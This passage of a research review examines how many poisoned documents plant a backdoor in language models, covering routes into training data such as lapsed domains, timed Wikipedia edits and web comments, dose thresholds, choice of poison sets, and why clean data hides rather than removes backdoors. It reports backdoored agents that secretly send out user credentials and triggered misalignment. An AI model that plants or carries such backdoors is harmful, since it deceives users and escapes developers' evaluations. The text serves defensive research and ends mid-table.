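# Data poisoning thresholds in language models, and what sparse or diffuse influence means for backdoor defense

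## Backdoors, poisoned documents and how a dose is measured

Data poisoning means placing examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. It is a security concern for large language models because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read, most of it from the public web.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies roughly two billion web pages in each regular release. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on judgments of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards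 good outcomes. Post-training datasets are much smaller, but they can still be poisoned. Organizations typically gather instructions and answers from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says attackers can exploit the difficulty of vetting this material.

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a circumstance such as a date. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor. The model continues English text in English unless a certain phrase appears, and then it switches to German. Somebody who does not know the phrase could test this model for months and see nothing odd. An attacker wants the model to behave normally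 whenever the trigger is absent because ordinary evaluations can then miss the backdoor. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. For example, an attacker may want a model to favor one car maker over another in every conversation.

### Who can reach the training data

Anyone who can put text on the web can try to poison pretraining data, and this may affect finished products as well as base models. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of small models and then gave them clean post-training. The resulting command-line agents still ran an attacker's command when the trigger appeared.

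Poisoning post-training data requires more access than posting on the web. Souly and colleagues mention that some of the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data could be working for an attacker, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less. An attacker can also contribute to an open dataset without being hired. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, from the software company ServiceNow, describes an attacker who adds poisoned examples to a dataset that developers already trust. An attacker who publishes a model has the most control. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns of poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model, which others download and build on) as well as poisoned datasets. Whoever trains a checkpoint controls all of its training data, so the minimum amount of poison needed matters mainly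 for attackers who control only a small share of the data, such as web posters and contractors.

Press reports often confuse data poisoning with planting text where a chatbot will look it up while answering. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, but its main example is a false report of the US president's death in an AI search summary. An operator can deal with planted search results by blocking the site they come from, but this doesn't undo the effect of text that has already shaped a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

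### From a web page to a training corpus

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so in practice.

The first concerned image collections, many large examples of which were lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloaded the pictures afresh. Some addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, and anyone who bought such a domain could serve a different picture from the one the compilers had seen. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain about 400 million and 750 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains for each dataset, served no pictures from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that an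 attacker could have poisoned.

The second way was through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve any vandalism present when a page is copied. The snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have timed edits to reach an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents. In practice, bans and limits on rapid editing would have kept the share well below that.

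The maintainers now know about these weaknesses, and six of the datasets have since come with cryptographic hashes, fingerprints of the original files that reveal when an image has been swapped. A strict check discards every image that doesn't match, whether it was changed by an attacker or only resized. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their originals. Hashes also don't help much with ordinary web text, because a general crawl has no trusted original to compare against. Carlini and colleagues poisoned nothing outside their own machines, and a search of two datasets found no sign that anyone else had used the domain trick.

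Text that gets into a crawl may also never reach a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. To test whether propaganda reaches models, the lab prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, with the openings of known articles. The Pravda pages themselves are mostly too recent for this model. It completed an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word; Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them, and the test cannot show which happened.

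Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put numbers on the steps in between. Their July 2026 study considers an attacker who owns no websites and merely leaves comments on other people's. They break the chance that a planted comment ends up in a pretraining corpus into three factors:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

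For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced existing comments in the crawled pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, rather than posting on live sites, and ran the altered pages through the openly published pipeline behind Dolma 3, a large pretraining corpus. The inserted text survived extraction, the step that strips a page down to plain text, in 71.9% of cases. Rules on features such as length and repetition then passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of those, for an overall filter pass rate of 5.5%. The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

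The poison had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the altered pages. An attacker who commented on every page that has comments would therefore alter about 0.13% of the crawl's documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%).

No real campaign would post that widely, so the number of attempts is a more useful figure. Suppose the attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus, the dose at which Souly and colleagues found that a simple backdoor takes hold. At 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. That rate is probably too high, because the 3.4% includes pages that accept comments only from registered users. In Graf and colleagues' tally of comment platforms, fewer than a quarter of the pages took comments without an account. Counting only those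 lowers the rate to about 0.03% and raises the attempts to around 800,000, still within the range of 100,000 to a million that Graf and colleagues give. Sites may also have bot defenses that don't show up in a saved page, and the big laboratories' private pipelines may filter more or less than Dolma 3's.

Other routes can fail because Common Crawl does not run scripts. Advertisements also put strangers' words on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text ads among more than a million ad units in the crawl, because scripts load the ads later. DFRLab found the same problem with Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media. Many of its pages were archived without their content.

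The content an attacker plants also matters. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, a fluent claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while a trigger string paired with harmful answers survived in 6.7% and random characters in 1.2%. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained long stretches of gibberish, so rephrasing would have removed most of what made them work. I would therefore treat the 190,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate for pipelines without rephrasing.

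### Counts and shares

Those two studies also differ in how much poisoned text each document contains, which shows why a dose needs a unit. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If 250 pages each contain one such comment, the corpus has 250 poisoned documents but only about 12,500 poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, more than thirty times as many.

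The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, here 250 in both cases. The poison share is the poisoned fraction of all the training data, and it depends on whether we count documents or tokens. If clean documents were on average half as long as poisoned ones, the share of tokens would be about twice the share of documents. When the poison consists of short comments on long pages, the share of tokens is smaller than the share of documents. A poison count can also include repeated texts. In their training experiments, Graf and colleagues made up each dose from only 40 distinct texts.

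Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model). This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the research that proposed it as the best use of a fixed computing budget. The corpus grows in proportion to the model, so the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of it as models get larger. The last row of the table shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the tokens, a share used in earlier experiments.

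| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poison share, by tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training data, large models are safer, because the attacker has to plant about 22 times as much text for the bigger model in the table as for the smaller one. If it needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, large models are easier targets, because the attacker's work stays the same while the developer gathers text from more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to plant them. Only experiments that vary model size and data size can show whether backdoors depend on the share or the number.

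Forty thousand Pravda pages are only about 0.002% of a two-billion-page crawl, but they are 160 times the 250 documents in the poisoning result. DFRLab cites that result to explain why such material is dangerous. But the result concerns a trigger that produces gibberish, and it does not show how many pages of propaganda would shift a model's account of the war in Ukraine.

### What counts as success

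The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of tests containing the trigger in which the model shows the implanted behavior. If a model switches to German in 90 of 100 such tests, the rate is 90%. This figure can mislead on its own, because a model that always answered in German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of tests without the trigger in which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for tests with phrases that resemble the trigger.

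Some behaviors can't be scored as simply present or absent. For the gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and compared the model's output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded by that point. Graf and colleagues, who planted opinions, measured how often a model gave the higher probability to the statement favoring the attacker's brand. Their unpoisoned models already did so slightly more than half the time, so a score of 60% on this measure is a modest shift, whereas 60% on the German test would mean the backdoor usually works.

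A threshold is the smallest dose at which a stated behavior appears at a stated rate in a stated training setup, and changing any of these can change it greatly. With 0.1% of the pretraining corpus poisoned, Zhang's largest model ran the attacker's command in roughly 92% of triggered tests. At 0.0005%, the rate was lower but still above zero. For the same model and backdoor, the threshold could therefore be as high as 0.1% if the backdoor must work 90% of the time, but it is at most 0.0005%, a dose two hundred times smaller, if any success counts. Experimenters also try only a handful of doses, so a published threshold is usually the smallest tested dose that worked.

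The setup also includes when the model is tested. Graf and colleagues' planted opinions showed clearly in base models but much more faintly after fine-tuning, so a dose that has a large enough effect at the end of pretraining may not have one in the assistant that people use.

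## How many poisoned documents a simple backdoor needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Their October 2025 paper, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes what was then the largest study of poisoning in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, the largest more than twenty times the size of the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but 100 were not.

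Earlier pretraining experiments could not have separated the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), the source of Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, poisoned 0.1% of the data and trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed share was also a fixed count. The 2025 experiment trained larger models on more text.

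### Four model sizes and three doses

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers ran every setup with three random seeds to see how much the outcome depended on chance.

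The experiments used gibberish partly because it is easy to measure in a base model at any point in training. A backdoor that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests is harder to study this way because a base model will continue harmful text anyway. The backdoor's effect becomes visible only after the model has learned to refuse.

For each test, a model continued 300 texts with and without the trigger. A rise in perplexity of 50 counts as success. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. The curves in Anthropic's summary of the work also show when each model learned the backdoor. The table gives the runs with 250 documents. Its third column multiplies the fraction of training completed by 250 to estimate how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on by then.

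| Parameters | Gibberish begins after | Poisoned documents met by then | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% of training | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | 55 to 60% | 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model learned the backdoor most slowly and ended with the weakest effect, but there is no steady trend among the larger models. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models began to produce gibberish after 20 to 25% of training, when they had trained on 100 to 125 of those documents, and their learning curves overlap so much that the sizes are hard to tell apart. I find these curves more persuasive than the final scores. Doubling the number of poisoned documents made the backdoor appear at least twice as early, which is roughly what one would expect if a model has to train on a certain number of them to learn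 it.

The experiments tested 100 and 250 poisoned documents but nothing in between, so the threshold lies somewhere in that gap. The training curves don't support a finer estimate, such as about 150 for the larger models, because a model that has trained on 150 poisoned documents partway through a run with 250 has seen them at a higher density than if the whole corpus contained only 150. Three seeds per setting are also too few to rule out an occasional failure at 250.

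### Larger models and larger corpora

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant because two effects cancel out. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which would lower the number, but more clean data might dilute the poison, which would raise it. If both effects were large, training a small model on an unusually big corpus would give a developer real protection. The main comparison would not show this because model and corpus grew together.

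The runs on half and double data test this by holding the model fixed. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and in all three cases gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on about 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens, and gibberish appeared after roughly 100 to 200. A fourfold increase in clean text made no visible difference to the number of poisoned documents needed for either model. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, derives a possible mechanism for this from a much simpler kind of network.

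The same runs allow a rough comparison of model sizes, because the small model on double data and the 2-billion-parameter model on half data read similar amounts of text (24 billion and about 20 billion tokens). The larger model learned the backdoor after somewhat fewer poisoned documents. The two ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence by itself, but other studies support it. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues concluded in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) that larger models are more susceptible, and Souly and colleagues consider their own results consistent with that. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a fine-tuning study of the open model Qwen 2.5, a backdoor needed 23 poisoned examples to work reliably in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and 15 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

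In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same 0.1% poisoning rate. They tested the finished agents with a trigger that occurs in ordinary file paths, counting a test as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the attacker's command. The attack succeeded in 13.1% of tests at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Because the agents had already gone through clean post-training, the trend may partly reflect how well larger models retain a backdoor, rather than how easily they acquire one.

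On this evidence, diluting the poison with clean data offers weak protection, and larger models are slightly easier to backdoor. This describes the results better than a strictly constant threshold does, and it is slightly worse for developers. But the evidence covers a limited range. Above 2 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues trained each model size on only one amount of data, so the two effects could still cancel out there. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, while developers train some models on trillions. Anthropic says it remains unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

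The experiment also doesn't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. All the poisoned documents followed one design and had the same average length, so the two numbers rose together. The distinction matters a lot for the attacker in Graf and colleagues' study, whose comments are far shorter. Anthropic remarks that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page bigger, but the main experiment did not test whether one long page can replace many short ones.

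### How the poison is spread through training

At each training step, the model processes a batch of texts, and the training software adjusts the weights once, based on the average error over the batch. Ten poisoned texts can therefore affect ten separate adjustments or only one, depending on how they are spread across batches.

To see whether this matters, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point and planted the backdoor that switches its output from English to German. This also tested whether the first result depended on the output breaking down into gibberish, because a model that switches language must keep writing sensible text.

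The experiments varied the share of poisoned texts in a poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch came (every step, every second step or every fifth). For a given share per poisoned batch, the attack success rate depended on how many poisoned texts the model had trained on, and the number of clean batches in between hardly mattered. In runs where the overall share of poisoned texts ranged from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on their number.

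When more of each batch was poisoned, the model had to see more poisoned texts before the backdoor worked. As a hypothesis for later work, Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments that include poison, and that packing more poisoned texts into one batch doesn't add adjustments. In another of their tests, every text in a batch was poisoned, and the backdoor took hold after about four batches of 1,024 texts, or roughly 4,000 poisoned texts in four adjustments.

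An attacker on the web would rarely run into this inefficiency. In the main experiment, 250 documents amounted to one per 48 million tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's corpus and one per billion in the largest model's. At that spacing, nearly every poisoned document would be the only one in its batch, so there would be almost as many poisoned adjustments as poisoned documents.

In the test with fully poisoned batches, a backdoor was no harder to plant late in pretraining, after the model had read more clean text. Souly and colleagues started from checkpoints at about 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, out of 143,000 in the full run, and four poisoned batches were enough each time. They used the same learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, for all three checkpoints. With the higher learning rate that Pythia's developers had originally used early in training,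 the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results but needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches.

### Fine-tuning and the fitted law

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. In one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, and the model still refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger.

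Every dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests with refusals, and the rest of the clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The refusals, which most directly oppose the backdoor, therefore never outnumbered the poisoned examples. The experiment did not test whether diluting the poison with many more refusals, such as a hundred times as many, would weaken the backdoor.

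The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger commercial model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For the German backdoor, they used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest. Because of the cost, the team did only one run for most numbers of poisoned examples in the largest dataset. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo than in Llama, and OpenAI does not disclose enough about its training method to explain the difference.

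Wan, Wallace and colleagues had already reported a count of this order in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), where as few as 100 poisoned examples made T5, an older Google model, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But according to Souly and colleagues, neither that study nor other early work on fine-tuning examined how an attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, and many of the papers reported only the share of data that was poisoned.

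To summarize the German experiment, they had a program search through many possible formulas for a simple one that fitted the results. It produced

success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With no poison, the exponent 0.9^β equals 1 and the predicted success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each further poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero the success rate approaches 1. Solving for the number of poisoned examples that gives a success rate s yields

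β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size, n, is inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect. For 80% success, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000.

Both numbers are well below the measured range of 50 to 90, so the formula as printed can't be used to set a safe limit. The gap may come from rounding, because the result depends heavily on the 0.9, and a value of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would give about 54 and 63. Souly and colleagues also warn that many formulas behave alike over the range they tested, and that small changes to the data can lead the search to a different one. The formula's shape is still informative. Over the tested range, an attacker needs only a few more examples when there is a hundred times more data. The Llama results fit a formula of the same kind, with different constants.

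The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The pattern was the same in Llama. A threshold from one fine-tuning run may therefore not apply to another developer's settings, even with the same model and data.

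The attack on Llama also depended on the order of the training data, and it worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and it was mostly ineffective by the end. When they all came at the end, 100 or more worked well at a constant learning rate but failed when the learning rate fell steadily toward zero, because the last changes to the weights were too small. Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even at a constant learning rate. Souly and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn.

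### Later tests of the count

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of count and share for a more complicated backdoor. Their agent does ordinary software work until the system date reaches a chosen year. It then adds a hidden command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker, without mentioning it in its reply. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as a success if the agent issued the hidden command in at least 90% of triggered tests.

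Again the number of poisoned examples predicted success, and success showed no steady trend with their share of the dataset. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. At 750, the attack could fail even when 49% of the dataset was poisoned. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean corpus gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, although they tested only a fourfold range of clean data.

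Their threshold is several times higher than the ones for German or gibberish. This may be because the behavior is harder, but the model, training settings and required success rate also differ. Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety guardrails than to produce gibberish. These results therefore don't support using 250 documents as a general minimum dose for language models.

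Near the threshold, chance played a large part. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with backdoor success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The threshold is therefore a range over which success becomes more likely. The four runs had almost identical training losses, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, so a developer watching the loss would have no warning that the model had learned a backdoor.

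The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models issued the command in at most 2% of tests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Clean data helped the attacker here by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a backdoor that formed only when the training data included clean examples. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user with a certain first name. The lists contained no German, but training on a model's output can pass on its behavior even when the text seems unrelated to that behavior. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of those lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included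 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't.

Neither longer training on the 5,000 poisoned lists nor clean data of a different kind, such as general instructions and answers, had this effect. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers. With 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor still needed about 500 poisoned ones.

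This poison is unusual because nothing in it displays the behavior, whereas the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments showed the model exactly what to do after the trigger. Even so, the result means that a count found with one kind of clean data need not hold with another. Clarke and colleagues also found a limit in the other direction, where more clean data weakened the backdoor once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. The gibberish documents were far rarer than that and still worked, so this limit must depend on the kind of poison or the training setup.

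### Some poisoned examples count for more

A poison count does not account for differences in how effective the poisoned examples are. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) measured these differences by fixing the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and changing only which examples they used. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

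The table shows their smaller experiments, which used 100 or 200 clean examples. For each backdoor, they trained models on 1,500 randomly chosen sets of poisoned examples, then used the same number of training runs to search for a stronger set.

| Behavior after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Average random set | Best random set | Set found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 4 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
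| Outputs a destructive command | 5 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agrees to harmful requests | 2 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

Four well-chosen examples would usually be enough for an attacker to install the refusal backdoor, though an experimenter who tried a few random sets would probably conclude that four are too few. The gap persisted in larger runs with nine poisoned and 900 clean examples, where random sets for the same backdoor averaged 20% and a chosen set reached 80%. It also appeared in Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, where two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones gave 16% on average and 72% when Muhamed and colleagues chose them.

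The strength of a set of poisoned examples depends on how they combine, as well as on how strong each is alone. For the refusal backdoor, a set built by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most had no effect with two examples, worked 33% of the time with three, and worked 76% of the time with four. Combining the four examples that were strongest individually gave only 49%, and four copies of the single strongest gave 0%. Repeated copies may therefore add much less than a raw count suggests, which matters for corpora where the same poisoned text appears on many pages.

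In another check, they diluted the poison by doubling the clean data around their chosen sets. When they trained as in their main tests, with every adjustment averaged over the entire dataset, the backdoors disappeared. When they trained on the same data in small batches, as developers normally do, some runs still reached success rates as high as 71%. This fits the suggestion that separate poisoned adjustments matter, since averaging over the whole dataset ties the poison's weight in each adjustment to its share of the data.

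Published thresholds based on randomly chosen poison may therefore overstate how many documents a careful attacker needs, at least in fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues did not test pretraining, where a search that requires hundreds of training runs would take far more compute. An attacker could search on small models instead, but sets chosen for one model did not always work better than random ones on others. Choosing documents carefully may also help less at the doses used in pretraining, because strong and weak documents would tend to average out among 250, whereas a set of four can easily contain no strong ones.

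## Why clean data often fails to dilute a backdoor

Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to correct what a model has learned about it. Training on an ordinary page mostly changes how the model handles ordinary pages, and a hundred thousand such pages can leave its response to a rare phrase almost unchanged. This would explain why the dose experiments found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A small regression shows how this could work.

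### A regression with two weights

Ridge regression fits a weighted sum of features to data and penalizes large weights. Let the output stand for how strongly a model shows the implanted behavior, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). It is the sum of two weights: w1 counts when the input contains the training task, and w2 counts when it contains the trigger. The data consist of P poisoned examples, which have both features and a target of 1, and C clean examples, which have only the task and a target of 0. The fit minimizes

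P(1 − w1 − w2)² + C·w1² + λ(w1² + w2²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. C multiplies only w1, because the clean examples have no trigger. The solution is

w2 = P / (P + λ + Pλ/(C + λ)) and w1 = λ·w2 / (C + λ)

As C grows, the last term in the first denominator approaches zero and w2 tends to P/(P + λ). This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on the amount of clean data. If the poison had no trigger, one weight would have to fit both kinds of example and would equal P/(P + C + λ), which is close to the poison share when C is large. The table gives the values for P = 250 and λ = 50.

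| Clean examples | Task weight w1 | Trigger weight w2 | Task and trigger together | Shift from poison without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00025 |

A million clean examples lower the response to a triggered task only from 0.91 to 0.83, but they almost eliminate it on the same task without the trigger. Clean data therefore hides the backdoor without disabling it, as Pallakonda and colleagues saw in their date-triggered agent. Because the value of λ is arbitrary, the regression cannot explain why backdooring a real model takes something like 250 documents rather than 25 or 2,500.

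Clarke and colleagues made nearly the same comparison in a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. Such training can make a model give misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to unrelated questions too. Without a trigger, 19 to 25% of the model's answers were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers reduced this to between 3 and 6%, about the level of the original model.

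When the poisoned examples carried a trigger, the model trained with the same 30,000 clean examples gave misaligned answers 49 to 54% of the time with the trigger and 3 to 5% without it. The trigger was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be malicious, and that instruction may itself account for part of the higher rate. But when the trigger was a meaningless tag, used with 6,000 poisoned examples, the rate was still 39 to 44%. Each setting had only two to four runs, but the gaps are far larger than the differences between runs.

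### Clean data that contains the trigger

The argument depends on the trigger being rare in clean text. If K clean examples contain it and show normal behavior, w2 tends to P/(P + K + λ) instead. Suppose an attacker chooses a word that occurs in one of every 10,000 clean documents. In a corpus of a million documents, K is 100 and w2 is 0.63. In a corpus of 100 million, K is 10,000 and w2 is only 0.02, so the poison's share of the data matters again. A real network might still use context to distinguish the poison from ordinary uses of the word, which this regression cannot do.

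Examples that show a model how to ignore the trigger should therefore weaken a backdoor far more than other clean data. According to the news article *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 such examples made a backdoor from 250 poisoned examples much weaker, and 2,000 basically eliminated it. For K = 2,000 the formula gives 0.11, although it doesn't account for the model seeing these examples after the poisoned ones. A developer has to know the trigger to write such examples.

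Mathematical work on simpler models makes the role of overlap more precise. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough. Their inputs are lists of numbers, and the poison is a point far out in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the distance r must satisfy

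r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/κ))

where n is the size of the training set, R the largest size of a clean input, τ a bound on how closely any clean input lines up with the poison's direction, and κ the weight that training gives to errors relative to the penalty. As τ approaches zero, the bound approaches 1/√κ and the size of the training set drops out. If the clean data doesn't vary at all in the poison's direction, the poisoned and clean linear models also make identical predictions on clean inputs. But an attacker who writes text cannot scale up a word the way one can scale up a point, so the result doesn't imply that one document could backdoor a language model.

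*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* analyzes the case in which clean data does vary in the trigger's direction. The theory covers a single artificial neuron and describes how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a share π of one class of training examples. If the neuron cannot adapt its features to the data, success depends on π times the square of the trigger's strength, so cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a feature, that feature turns toward the trigger, and success depends on π times the fourth power of the strength, so the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments with small image datasets, networks that learn features also needed weaker triggers at every share tested.

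This helps explain why poisoning modern networks takes less poisoned data than linear theory predicts. But it doesn't imply that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows, because a smaller poisoned share still lowers the success rate for a trigger of fixed strength. That number is constant in the two-weight regression because the clean data there is assumed to have no overlap with the trigger. In a large language model, the overlap for a rare phrase is probably close to zero but not exactly zero.

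### Homeopathic learning

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. When the trigger appears in a conversation unrelated to the poisoned task, only w2 counts, and in the table it rises from 0.45 to 0.83 as the amount of clean data grows. A much stronger example is Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor, which formed only when clean number lists accompanied the poisoned ones. In November 2026 they named the effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

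The poisoned lists contained no German, so the effect might have occurred only with hidden signals of that kind. Clarke and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of poison with visible content. The last two columns show how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poison | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that game a grading rule | 970 alone, 194 in the mixture | 776 | 6.7% | 15.7% |
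| Archaic bird names | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Mislabeled images of digits | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

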